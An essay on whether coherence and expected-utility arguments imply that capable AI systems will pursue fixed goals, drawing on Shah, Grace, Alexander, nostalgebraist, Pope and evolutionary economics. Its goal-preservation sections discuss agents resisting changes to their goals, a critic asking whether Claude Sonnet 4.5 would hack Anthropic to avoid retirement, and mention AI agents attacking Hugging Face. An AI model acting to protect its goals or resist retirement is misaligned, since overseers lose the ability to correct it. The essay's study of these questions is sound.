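If every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function, then learning that capable agents behave like expected-utility maximisers would tell us little about what they will do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in 2018 against people who used coherence arguments to conclude that machines will pursue goals in the world. Shah thinks people will probably build such machines, but that the mathematics alone gives no reason to expect them.

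### A utility function for a twitching robot

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its program jerks its one arm left, then right, then left. We give the robot one point of utility for each jerk that matches the program and none for any other. The sequence left, right, left scores 3, and the seven other sequences of three jerks score 2 or less, so the robot maximises this function. In general, let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. We set U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. This works for any agent whose actions depend on h, however clever or stupid.

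A researcher who co-wrote an earlier paper using the same construction noticed that it needs a repair. Suppose the robot's second jerk throws it off a table and breaks it. If the robot follows its program, it scores 2 and stops. If it jerked the other way, it would score nothing for that step, but it would survive and could score a point on each of the next ten, for a total of 11 including the first jerk. Saving itself would then have higher utility than following its program. The repair is to give no utility at any step after the first departure from the program. Jerking the other way then scores only 1, so falling off the table is the best option again.

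The construction works because it attaches utility to whole histories. Suppose instead that utility depends only on where the arm is after each step, and that the robot could have kept its arm still. When the arm is on the left, the robot moves it right, so u(right) must be at least u(left). When the arm is on the right, the robot moves it left, so u(left) must be at least u(right). The two must therefore be equal, so the robot is indifferent to where its arm is. Now suppose each jerk also reduces utility by a small amount c, perhaps because it uses battery charge. Then u(right) − c ≥ u(left) and u(left) − c ≥ u(right). Adding these gives −2c ≥ 0, which is false for any positive c. No function of this kind fits the robot, just as none fits someone who falls for a money pump.

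People care about histories, which counts against requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given time. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. If only her final location mattered, she would have paid twice for nothing, but she wanted a holiday and got one. One commenter on Shah's essay concluded that functions of states are too restrictive for most of the arguments people want to make, and functions of histories are too permissive.

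Shah suggests thinking of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and we might have to list an agent's choice from each. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If it also satisfies the other axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine its choices between the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The twitching robot's utility function doesn't shorten the description in this way. We can't write the function down until we know what the robot would do after every history, and then we no longer need it to describe the robot's choices.

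Ronny Fernandez gives a possible answer to the objection in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He grants that every object in the universe maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to all others. But he argues that if it is a good idea for you to model something as an expected-utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you.

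Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn a similar idea into a measurement. They ask whether an agent's policy looks more like the result of optimising something or the result of chance. Let R be the process of picking a reward function at random and then a near-optimal policy for it, and let P be the process of picking a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

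G(π) = Pr(π | R) / Pr(π | P).

If R and P are equally likely beforehand, and we judge there is a 75 per cent chance that π came from R, then G = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A stricter version uses reward functions that give rewards in only a few situations, so a good policy has to plan ahead to reach them.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 artificial worlds with ten states and four actions each. They computed an optimal policy for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy's actions left the state unchanged. Policies rated as goal-directed did this less and reached more of the other states. The worlds were tiny, and the researchers had made the goal-directed policies themselves, so the result does not establish that the method would find goals in a person or a large AI system. But it shows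 that the triviality objection is no longer convincing once we ask which utility functions are simple or common enough to be worth considering.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have known about this problem for much longer. Paul Samuelson acknowledged in 1937 that any observable behaviour might conceivably result from maximising utility. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson argues in *Altruism and morality* (2025) that nobody could falsify the theory. Suppose a diner chooses steak over fish on one visit to a restaurant and fish over steak on the next. Her choices look inconsistent, but the steak may have disappointed her, or she may have seen a report about mad cow disease. If someone prefers an option worth $4 to one worth $5, a defender of the theory can say they enjoy losing or like to see others win. We can't observe utility, so we can't show that someone is failing to maximise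 it.

Hodgson does not think that this makes the theory a tautology, because a tautology is true by definition and people might not be maximising anything, even if their choices look consistent. He also thinks that an unfalsifiable theory can be useful, but he objects that a theory that fits people, rats and bacteria equally well doesn't explain why people do what they do. He argues that the successful predictions of economists such as Gary Becker came from extra assumptions about what people want. He quotes two defenders of the theory, Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing, who concede part of this when they write that the rational choice model "expresses but does not explain" preferences.

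The argument works only if nobody has decided beforehand what counts as the same option. If an experimenter has decided this, a defender who wants to treat steak on Monday and steak on Tuesday as different options must say what the relevant difference was, and we can often check whether the diner knew or cared about it.

Hodgson also argues that the theory can't accommodate altruism, because altruism can leave the altruist worse off, and under the theory nobody voluntarily lowers their own utility. This is less convincing, because utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense measures preference rather than benefit. A woman who gives away her savings may be poorer and unhappier afterwards and still prefer the result. The objection is stronger against economists who say that people give because it makes them feel good, since that is a claim about motives that the mathematics does not support.

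### Pressure from inside the agent

Grace agrees that any behaviour fits some utility function, but she thinks coherence arguments can still help us predict what agents will do. Even if they don't rule out any behaviour, they could make some behaviour much more likely. She also points out that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it.

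She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is enjoying sitting and talking. In the second car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the first will probably stay where it is, while the second will probably drive off once the couple resolve their disagreement.

An agent's own wants can conflict in a similar way. Grace describes a bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for roughly what $5 would have bought. The bot may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or may just like agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs these differently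 with each offer, it is wasting something it cares about and has a reason to change. Its owner and makers also have a reason to change it, and a less wasteful competitor might replace it.

Grace expects such changes to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. Suppose a creature has no settled view about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of red and blue trades. It will then waste less and get more of what it wants, just as a company usually achieves more under one chief executive than under three who take turns and reverse each other's policies. So Grace thinks pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards behaviour that looks goal-directed.

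Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that computers have sometimes quickly done things that took humans that long. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. Someone who overpays slightly for a gym may never notice, may not think a dollar is worth the trouble, and can't rewrite her tastes anyway. A machine with access to its own code might find it easier to change its preferences, but it would still have to meet the other conditions.

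Even if the pressure had its full effect, the result might not be an agent with one fixed goal. The creature with the balls would still want both colours, and might lose interest in red balls next year. Some odd preferences would also survive. Grace grants that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not inconsistent, so it has no reason of its own to change. If the creature is a machine, its owner might have a reason to change it. Suppose she refuses to buy a red ball for $13 and her machine then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The two of them together could have done better. The pressure in this case comes from the owner's preferences, and it pushes the machine towards whatever she wants.

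Shah says he accepts Grace's argument if it starts from an agent that cares about things, and probably about simple things, but he thinks that starting point already assumes goal-directedness. He and Grace agree on how coherence would affect an agent with ordinary goals, and neither thinks coherence arguments explain where those goals come from.

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2026 and argued that Shah's objection misses the point. If developers train a system by grading the results of its actions, they will give low grades to strategies that keep returning to where they started. Training should therefore remove any strong preference for a history full of pointless trades, and natural selection should do the same in animals. His example is the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision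 would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

Another participant replied that this is a reasonable argument but depends on how people train machines, which supplies the premise that Shah found missing, that the agent cares about outcomes. To illustrate why coherence alone can't supply it, the participant imagined a classroom stock market in which no pupil wants the play money and they all want prices to match their favourite numbers. The pupils would ignore easy profits while doing exactly what they liked. Someone else objected that these pupils would soon run out of money, so anyone who traded more consistently would dominate the market. This is a good point about markets, and it applies to AI systems if training or competition removes wasteful ones in the same way. But the remaining systems could use their resources for many different ends, and could change those ends over time.

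### Producing an effect and aiming at it

An agent can also produce an outcome reliably without aiming at it. Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, imagines a machine that moves forward, sweeps its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Someone watching it would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue objects. But in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, to no effect, each time it enters. If we fit a lens that inverts the colours, it shoots yellow objects instead. It doesn't try to stop us from fitting the lens or correct for it afterwards.

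Intelligence makes no difference unless the robot uses it to decide what to shoot. Alexander imagines giving the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms and lenses but can't control the laser. The module might be horrified to find the robot shooting yellow objects, but the laser would keep firing at whatever the camera registered as blue.

We could try to keep the description by giving the robot a more complicated goal, such as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot just executes its program and isn't maximising or minimising anything. If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the robot's builders, who perhaps wanted to fight enemies in blue uniforms. Writers on evolution make a similar distinction when they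 call animals adaptation-executers.

We can test whether an agent is aiming at an effect by changing the circumstances so that its usual behaviour no longer produces that effect, and seeing whether it finds another way. Alexander later applied this idea to people. A dieter may feel an urge to eat the cookie in front of him, but he would not press a button that teleported a cookie from a shop into his stomach, and he would press one that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but not a button that took away the wish. Alexander thinks only the boy has something like a real preference. One person can have both kinds of motive, so asking whether people in general have goals may be too crude.

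Even if an agent passed this test, we still wouldn't know exactly what it wants. One commenter, Wei Dai, described a robot that does plan. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and chooses the shots that will leave the fewest blue cells. The robot has a stored objective, but the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so it's unclear what the objective refers to. Another commenter saw less of a problem for humans, because we can ask people what they want. They might answer that they are not sure and would like to think about it more.

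A useful model of a machine may also describe a goal that appears nowhere in the machine's code. Alexander thinks the computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization IV only executes a very long program, but he predicts its moves quite well by supposing that it wants to win. He expects it to attack a city he leaves undefended and to build pikemen against his cavalry. Fernandez would rightly say that the program seems goal-directed to Alexander, but Alexander's successful predictions do not show that the program contains a goal, let alone one that it would defend.

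### The fixed-goal agent

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), observed that people who write about future AI often take for granted much more than a utility function. The assumptions on his list include the following:

- The machine has a single terminal goal.
- The goal is a fixed part of the machine's structure, and nothing that happens inside the machine will ever change it.
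- The process that governs everything else in the machine works towards this goal, or at least the machine behaves as if it did.
- This process decides which of the machine's abilities to use and how to use them.
- The abilities pursue subgoals of their own, and do so very effectively.

nostalgebraist is not concerned with whether the preferences of such a fixed-goal agent are consistent, only with why we should assume that they never change. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which apply only at a single time, don't answer this question.

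His main counterexample is people, whose goals change and who often welcome the change. Writers on AI often compare the rapid progress they expect from machines with how quickly humans surpassed other apes, but he sees no reason to think humans did so by being more like fixed-goal agents. He plans and reasons in many areas of his own life and finds no single goal that directs all of it. If humans became intelligent without such a goal, machines may be able to as well.

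nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, asks why the goal should be the only part of a mind that is immune to learning. A child who loves spaceships at eight might love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of magnetic materials at thirty. Her values grow along with her understanding. A fixed-goal agent would also learn that its idea of a spaceship had been childish, but it would go on using all its adult abilities to serve that idea.

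He thinks our values have to be open to revision because they are about things in the world, and our picture of the world changes. A parent might say that she loves her child no matter what. If she then learns of a machine that could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's, she may realise that her love had conditions she had never thought about. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, commented that the parent's values need not have changed, because they may always have depended on the situation and she may only have described them more accurately.

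As Turner's comment suggests, it can be hard to decide whether a goal has changed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines whose permanent goal is to do what humans want, but which are uncertain what that is. Such a machine might be 95 per cent sure that its owner would like a coffee, but hold back because of a 5 per cent chance that fetching it would be a disaster. It would revise its views about what to do as it learned, and people could correct it, even though its highest goal never changed. We might even say that the girl who loved spaceships had a fixed goal, to pursue whatever she came to find most worthwhile. But then almost any learner would be a fixed-goal agent, much as utility functions over histories make everything a maximiser. The claim that an agent has a fixed goal is interesting only if the goal is specific enough for learning to conflict with it.

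### Why an agent would protect its goal

The usual argument that goals will not change is that agents have a reason to protect them. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. More generally, suppose an agent with utility function u could switch to v. If it keeps u, it will choose x, the best available option according to u. If it switches, it will choose y, the best according to v. Since u(x) ≥ u(y), the agent can't expect to gain by switching, and it will usually lose. This assumes that the switch has no other benefits, such as deterring rivals.

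nostalgebraist accepts this argument, but points out that it does not explain how an agent would come to have a fixed goal in the first place. It supports fixed goals only in agents that already judge the whole future by one utility function. The dieter in Alexander's example would get rid of his urge if he could, so his urge does not protect itself.

Even an agent that plans carefully need not judge the future by its current values. Suppose a collector wants stamps, which are scarce, and someone offers her a pill that would make her want pebbles instead. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, let V_0 be the value she gives to states now, and let V_t be the value she will give to them at time t. If she wants to maximise V_0(s_1) + V_0(s_2) + …, she will refuse the pill, because it would leave her with fewer stamps. If she only wants to be satisfied with what she has at each time, she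 will maximise V_1(s_1) + V_2(s_2) + … and take the pill, because pebbles are everywhere. Many people presumably care about both sums. They would refuse Gandhi's pill but might take one that let them enjoy cheaper wine.

After Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, one critic said the model seemed to have all the features that are supposed to lead a machine to protect itself. He asked whether anyone would predict that it would hack into the company to prevent its retirement. This is a fair challenge to people who think capable systems in general will protect their goals. But their argument applies to Sonnet 4.5 only if the model has goals for the time after its retirement. If it doesn't, its failure to resist would not refute the argument.

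### Could changeable goals become fixed?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that agents don't have to start with fixed goals. He thinks Yudkowsky expects goals to be unstable at first and to become more stable through training or the agent's changes to itself, because agents with stable goals are better at steering the future.

Bensinger gives the example of Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort. Human Alice therefore has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and the werewolf has a reason to do the same kind of thing to her. They might also agree to become a single agent whose goals are a compromise between theirs. Each would prefer some stable arrangement to endless conflict, even if they disagree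 about which one.

This is a better answer to nostalgebraist than the argument about Gandhi, since it describes how a changeable agent might become a fixed one. But it still assumes that each version of Alice has goals for the times when the other is in control, can foresee the conflict, and can bind her successor. The girl who loved spaceships, by contrast, probably had no plans at eight for what she would study at thirty, and her later interests did not undo anything she had achieved. She had little reason to prevent the change, and preventing it would have deprived her of something she later valued.

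Another commenter argued that an agent which is not optimising a goal will be liable to rewrite itself, but said this was not a theorem and he hoped it was false. His possible counterexample was a satisficer, which accepts any option it considers good enough and can be content to stay that way without maximising anything. He also thought that a mind whose goals kept shifting would still pursue most of the intermediate aims that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, such as acquiring resources. If so, some of the dangers people attribute to fixed-goal agents would not depend on the goal being fixed.

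### Many values for many situations

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the idea that a learning system will have one goal. He argued that training strengthens whatever computations led to good results in the situations the system encountered, so the system ends up with many values that are active in different situations and keep changing as it encounters new ones. This is the central idea of shard theory, in which a "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. A parent's love for her child might be a shard.

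Pope also argues that a system may have good reasons to add new values. Suppose someone has learned not to steal, not to kill and to be kind, and now has to choose between charities. Her existing values don't help her much, so she considers utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most happiness. This helps her choose a charity, but it might also justify stealing in some cases. Because that conflicts with her older values, she has reason to limit utilitarianism to certain situations, modify it, or give it up. Pope thinks that much of moral philosophy consists of resolving conflicts between values in this way, and that machines with learned values will probably do something similar.

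If Pope is right, an agent can protect its present values and still change. It can adopt a new value because that value helps in situations the older ones don't cover, and the older ones limit how far the new one can interfere with them. But his account is a sketch based mainly on how people think and how learning systems work in general, and it doesn't rule out one value coming to dominate the others.

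Pope expects some movement towards coherence. He thinks sufficiently intelligent parts of a mind should agree on a policy that none could improve on without harming another, and the mind would then act as though it had a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar argument about parts that trade with each other. But the parts could make a new agreement when the mind learned something or acquired another value, so having a utility function at each moment would not give it a fixed goal.

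Vladimir Nesov, replying to nostalgebraist, accepted that early advanced machines might not be fixed-goal agents, but expected them to build some. He reasoned that fixed-goal agents are best at achieving goals, so a civilisation that never built any would waste most of what the universe has to offer. This would give even minds whose goals can change a motive to build one. But a mind that expects to learn more about what it values would also have a reason to hesitate, because it might give permanent control to a goal it later regrets.

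## What natural selection builds: models of evolved wants

Humans and other animals got their first goals from natural selection, which works by a single criterion: a trait spreads if its carriers leave more descendants than creatures without it. Biologists call the expected contribution of a trait's carriers to later generations the trait's fitness. They count help to relatives as well as to offspring, since relatives often carry the same trait. People want food, company, status and sex, and many of them want few children or none, so selection by a single criterion need not produce a mind whose single objective is to reproduce.

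### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, attribute that expectation to a common confusion. People conclude that animals strive to reproduce because they merge evolution, which only looks like goal-seeking, with some mechanisms inside animals that really do seek goals. These mechanisms represent a certain state of the world and regulate behaviour until it comes about. Evolution looks similar because designs that reproduce well become more common, but selection only affects which mechanisms later generations inherit. It can't adjust an animal's behaviour at the moment of choice to whatever would produce the most offspring.

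Their main example is the Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from their earliest years. As adults they showed little sexual interest in each other. Among our foraging ancestors, children who grew up together were usually close relatives, and inbreeding made genetic disease more likely. Selection therefore seems to have favoured a mechanism that reduces sexual interest between people who spent their first years together. In the kibbutz, this mechanism led people to avoid suitable partners.

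Tooby and Cosmides think this behaviour comes from a mechanism that selection built in the past, now operating in present conditions, so it need not be advantageous today. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would look for a hidden advantage, and might suggest that strangers make better partners because they are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides object that anyone can construct such an account by adding assumptions until the behaviour comes out as advantageous. Utility functions over whole histories raise much the same problem.

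Creatures of this kind are adaptation-executers, which means they act on the drives and habits that selection gave their ancestors, without themselves aiming at reproduction. Yudkowsky brought the idea to readers interested in AI with *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Fifty thousand years ago, he writes, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important foods. Today it leads them to ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. Someone may want chocolate, plan how to get more of it, put on weight, go on fewer dates and have fewer children. Each step makes sense given the taste, but the taste originally spread because it helped people have more children. It doesn't adjust when it stops serving that function, just as, in Yudkowsky's comparison, a toaster doesn't redesign itself when someone tries to cram in a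 whole loaf.

An animal that maximises fitness given what it expects could still eat too much if its expectations suit an older world in which food was scarce. Outdated expectations don't explain why people use contraception, though, because people know that it prevents births and usually use it for that reason. A creature that was trying to reproduce and only had outdated beliefs would stop using contraception once it learned the facts.

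Selection also does not supply a single objective that a whole animal could adopt. Tooby and Cosmides point out that sexual reproduction divides an animal's genes into sets that are passed on in different ways, so what spreads one set may hinder another. Mitochondrial genes, for example, are inherited only from mothers, so one that gave its carriers more daughters and far fewer sons could spread even if it reduced their total number of children. Strictly speaking, fitness is therefore a property of genes or inherited designs, not of individuals.

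### Why creatures want food and not just descendants

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky discusses a creature that cares only about its descendants and works out everything else from that goal. It would eat because it understood that starving animals don't reproduce, and it would see no point in sex with a condom. He thinks selection could in principle have produced such a creature, and he explains its absence by the order in which abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards such as the taste of fat for millions of years before any could foresee that eating fat in autumn would help them survive the winter and breed in spring. When our ancestors began to plan, it took only a small change for them to plan how to get the things they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with a concept of fitness would have meant rebuilding the whole system, and nobody had the concept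 until recently. On this account, humans ended up with many separate desires instead of a single desire for fitness.

On this account, our many wants are largely an accident of history, and Yudkowsky suggests that another billion years of selection might have removed them. Some economists have argued that even if selection could produce any utility function, it would often favour one that values things other than descendants.

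These models begin from a standard economic problem. The owner of a firm (the principal) wants profit, but the manager (the agent) knows more about the daily business. The owner therefore writes a contract under which the manager also makes the firm profitable by pursuing his own interests. In the evolutionary version, natural selection is the principal, the animal is the agent, and the animal's utility function is the contract. Utility functions that lead their carriers to have more offspring become common, so the outcome can resemble what a designer would have chosen, even though nobody designs it.

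Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, uses a comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue to explain why animals would have utility functions. If an animal's surroundings never changed, inherited routines would be enough. Utility functions become useful when the animal meets situations that are new or too complicated for a routine. Deep Blue couldn't search to the end of a game, so it looked some moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by the pieces left and how they stood. Taking a piece is only a means to winning, but a score for pieces guides play when the end of the game is too far ahead to search. Scores also let an animal inherit fewer instructions, since with one number for each food it needs no separate rule for every pair of foods.

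Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a forager that must decide where to look for each of several foods and how long to spend on each. Its rate of reproduction depends on the combination of foods it eats, so a balanced diet may be best. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for many generations, selection could fix both decisions, and the forager would need no wants. If the best places change too fast for selection to track, the forager has to find them itself. It then does best with a utility function that values each combination of foods by its effect on reproduction. This lets it combine the information about diet that selection built into the function over generations with its own knowledge of where food is.

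The forager will never have enough offspring to learn from, even though it could in principle judge its choices directly by the offspring they produce. Suppose option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B gives one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. The expected numbers are 5/3 for A and 4/3 for B. A creature with no prior preference tries each option once, sticks with whichever gave it more, and flips a coin if they tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and a tie also has probability 4/9. The creature therefore settles on A with probability 4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3, and on B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

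After the trials, this creature can expect 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56. A creature born with a liking for A can expect 5/3, or about 1.67. If two lineages started at the same size and kept to these averages, the one with the inbuilt liking would be almost twice as large after ten generations. The creature therefore does better by wanting whatever went with having offspring in the past than by counting its own.

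### Wants that make up for ignorance

The difficulty of learning from a few births is one reason to want intermediate things. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, add another, which applies even to a creature that has no time to experiment. In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It will survive to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It can't observe these probabilities, but it forms estimates of them, p̂ and q̂, from what it sees. It gets utility 1 from success and an extra utility y from the act of accepting, so it accepts when

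p̂ + y > q̂.

If the animal always drew the right conclusions from the evidence, the best value of y would be zero, so that it cared only about success. If its estimates are faulty, some other value of y will usually be better. Suppose a meal would raise its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.83, mainly because a famine may be coming. The animal knows nothing about famines and thinks the meal would lower its chance from 0.80 to 0.79. If it wanted only to succeed, it would refuse the meal. With y = 0.02, it values eating at 0.79 + 0.02 = 0.81 and refusing at 0.80, so it eats.

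Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder for selection to improve an animal's beliefs than to change its tastes. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right degree of liking, however complicated the connection between carrots and survival. To replace the liking with knowledge, a brain would need built-in information about vitamin A, how it affects the body, and how those effects influence reproduction. A summary of what people know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and probably still be less useful than our tastes.

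In this model, a want only has to be strong enough to make up for the part of its object's contribution to fitness that the animal fails to foresee. An animal that likes sex and understands that courtship leads to it, for instance, does not need to like courtship too. The strength of a want also depends on the cases where the animal is close to indifferent, because a slightly stronger want changes what the animal does only in those cases.

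In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) work out when fitness is the best thing to want. If an animal had all the information that selection has built into its ancestry, as well as its own observations, a utility function equal to fitness would be best. If its genes could specify a response to everything it might observe, it could be an automaton. Between these extremes, where the animal and its ancestry each have information that the other lacks, the best utility function is fitness plus a term for the action itself.

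Suppose an animal digs for roots. Let x be its effort, let θ be the unknown return on effort, and let x²/2 be the cost of the effort in lost offspring, so that its fitness is y = θx − x²/2. The history of the species suggests a return of s, the animal's own impression suggests t, and the best estimate combines them as ws + (1−w)t. In this case Rayo and Robson's optimal utility function is

U = y + (w / (1−w)) · (sx − x²/2).

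If s = 4, t = 2 and w = ½, the best estimate of the return is 3. The best effort is also 3, which gives an expected fitness of 3 × 3 − 4.5 = 4.5. An animal that wanted only offspring would rely on its own impression, maximise 2x − x²/2, and stop at an effort of 2. Its expected fitness would be 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. An animal with the optimal utility function maximises (2x − x²/2) + (4x − x²/2) = 6x − x², which leads it to an effort of 3. It likes digging for its own sake and keeps digging even when it thinks that more digging will reduce its number of offspring, but on average it leaves more offspring than the animal that wants only offspring.

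The calculation assumes that the animal doesn't question its tastes. An animal that could ask why it likes digging might take the liking as a sign that digging is beneficial, and would then count the same evidence twice.

The extra terms in these models disappear when the animal knows enough, which makes a variety of wants look like a remedy for ignorance. This doesn't show that a more intelligent creature would have a single objective, because the models describe what selection would favour over many generations, not what a creature would do when it learned more. Someone who finds out why she likes sweet food doesn't start wanting more descendants as a result, and she would have no reason to adopt that want, just as Gandhi had no reason to take the pill.

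### When temptation is useful

Selection may also favour wants that depend on what else is available. A salad is less attractive beside a grilling steak, and cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. Samuelson and Swinkels explain this with an ancestor who could get meat by hunting or by eating what was in front of him. He could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, because he could see herds move and conditions change. He was worse at judging whether he could safely skip a meal, because a famine might come after many years of plenty. So he should usually trust his judgement about hunting, but distrust any feeling that he need not eat.

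Suppose eating a steak gives him 2 units of pleasure, and leaving one uneaten in front of him causes him 3 units of displeasure. The difference between eating and refusing is then 5, so he will refuse only if he thinks eating will do him more than 5 units of harm. When he considers a hunt, there is no steak to leave uneaten, so he stays at home if he thinks the danger outweighs the 2 units of pleasure. If steak had a fixed utility of 5, he would go on hunts that he rightly thought too dangerous, and if it were 2, he would too readily refuse food that he needed.

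His choices can look irrational. He eats steak if a restaurant serves it, yet he may prefer a restaurant that doesn't. An agent with a fixed utility for each meal would never prefer a menu with an option removed, since it could always ignore that option. This conflict would have helped the ancestor in the conditions that shaped him. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that it is not a mistake of evolution or a result of modern surroundings.

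The result depends on their assumption that the animal processes all its information by one rule. If it could weigh evidence about famines and evidence about herds correctly, it would again do best to want only success. They admit that a single rule for every situation is unrealistic, but argue that any real brain must use rules that are coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. We could also fit a utility function to the ancestor's choices by treating "salad" and "salad beside a steak" as different outcomes, but his conflict would remain.

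### Does selection build a utility function at all?

The comparison with a principal works only if the utility function does more than describe choices, because something in the animal has to respond to new situations. Robson and Robalino argue that utility is neural activity that causes choices, and suggest more tentatively that it is also a feeling of pleasure.

Because neural activity is noisy, they think the brain should adapt its utility scale to circumstances, so that it makes fewer mistakes when choosing between the options it actually meets. This would help to explain why people get used to good fortune and care about whether things are improving. Such a utility function would guide choices but would change over a person's life. *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026), which Cambridge University Press scheduled for about 30 September 2026, brings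 this work together with models of impatience and risk.

Robson cites a card experiment as evidence that feelings guide choice. People drew from four decks. Two gave small gains and occasional moderate losses. The other two gave larger gains but occasional very large losses, and were worse on average. Healthy people began to avoid the bad decks before they could say why, and skin measurements showed that they reacted to those decks unconsciously. People with damage to a region at the front of the brain had no such reaction, and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why they were worse. This suggests that people need more than reasoning to choose well, but it doesn't establish that all their feelings add up on one scale.

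Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, doubts that Robson has explained the evolution of utility functions. In Robson's formal model, a "two-armed bandit", a creature repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds. Vromen finds it hard to believe that our ancestors faced a problem much like this, and says Robson gives no evidence that they did. He also notes that other researchers use novelty and complexity to explain the evolution of intelligence without assuming that intelligent behaviour consists of maximising a utility function.

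Vromen defends Robson against a charge of circularity. Robson uses economic theory to work out which design would reproduce fastest, and the answer could have been a creature that maximises nothing. But the answer depends on which designs were competing, and Vromen thinks Robson gives too little thought to the alternatives. He points to other work in evolutionary theory that describes the mind as a set of specialised mechanisms and simple rules that do well in particular circumstances. The mechanism behind the behaviour in the kibbutz fits this description. It reduces sexual interest in response to one fact about childhood, and it need not compare incest with food or safety on a common scale.

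An animal that follows a simple rule can also end up behaving like a maximiser. In theory, a bird that feeds on scattered patches of food should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there falls to the best average rate it could get across the whole area, counting travel time. The bird can't know that average in advance. According to Robson, the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston showed in 1985 that a bird could learn it by following a simple rule, and do as well as possible in the long run. The bird's early choices might look foolish, but an observer might later be unable to tell its choices from a maximiser's.

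So the case for an evolved utility function is strongest when a creature has to make many new trade-offs between the same goods, and weaker for recurring problems that a separate mechanism could handle. Vromen allows that Robson's conclusions might be true even if his arguments fail. Mechanisms that share one body must also settle their conflicts, and a common scale is one way to do so, though simulated agents with several drives use others.

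### Shared luck and independent luck

Even if selection does build preferences, they may not satisfy the axioms. In a simple model of creatures that reproduce asexually, a safe trait gives each carrier exactly 1.8 offspring, while a risky trait gives each carrier either 1 or 3 with equal odds.

If chance affects each carrier of the risky trait independently, about half the carriers in a large population have 1 offspring and half have 3. The risky population multiplies by 2.0 each generation and the safe one by 1.8. After twenty generations, the risky population is about 1,050,000 times its original size and the safe one about 127,000.

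Now suppose the outcome depends on the weather, and every carrier of the risky trait has 3 offspring in a good season and 1 in a bad one. One good and one bad season together multiply the risky population by 3 × 1 = 3, an average of √3, or about 1.73, per generation. The safe population multiplies by 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 over the same two seasons. After ten good seasons and ten bad ones, the risky population has grown about 59,000-fold, less than half as much as the safe one. The numbers of good and bad seasons won't always be equal, but their shares even out over time, so the safe population almost certainly outgrows the risky one eventually.

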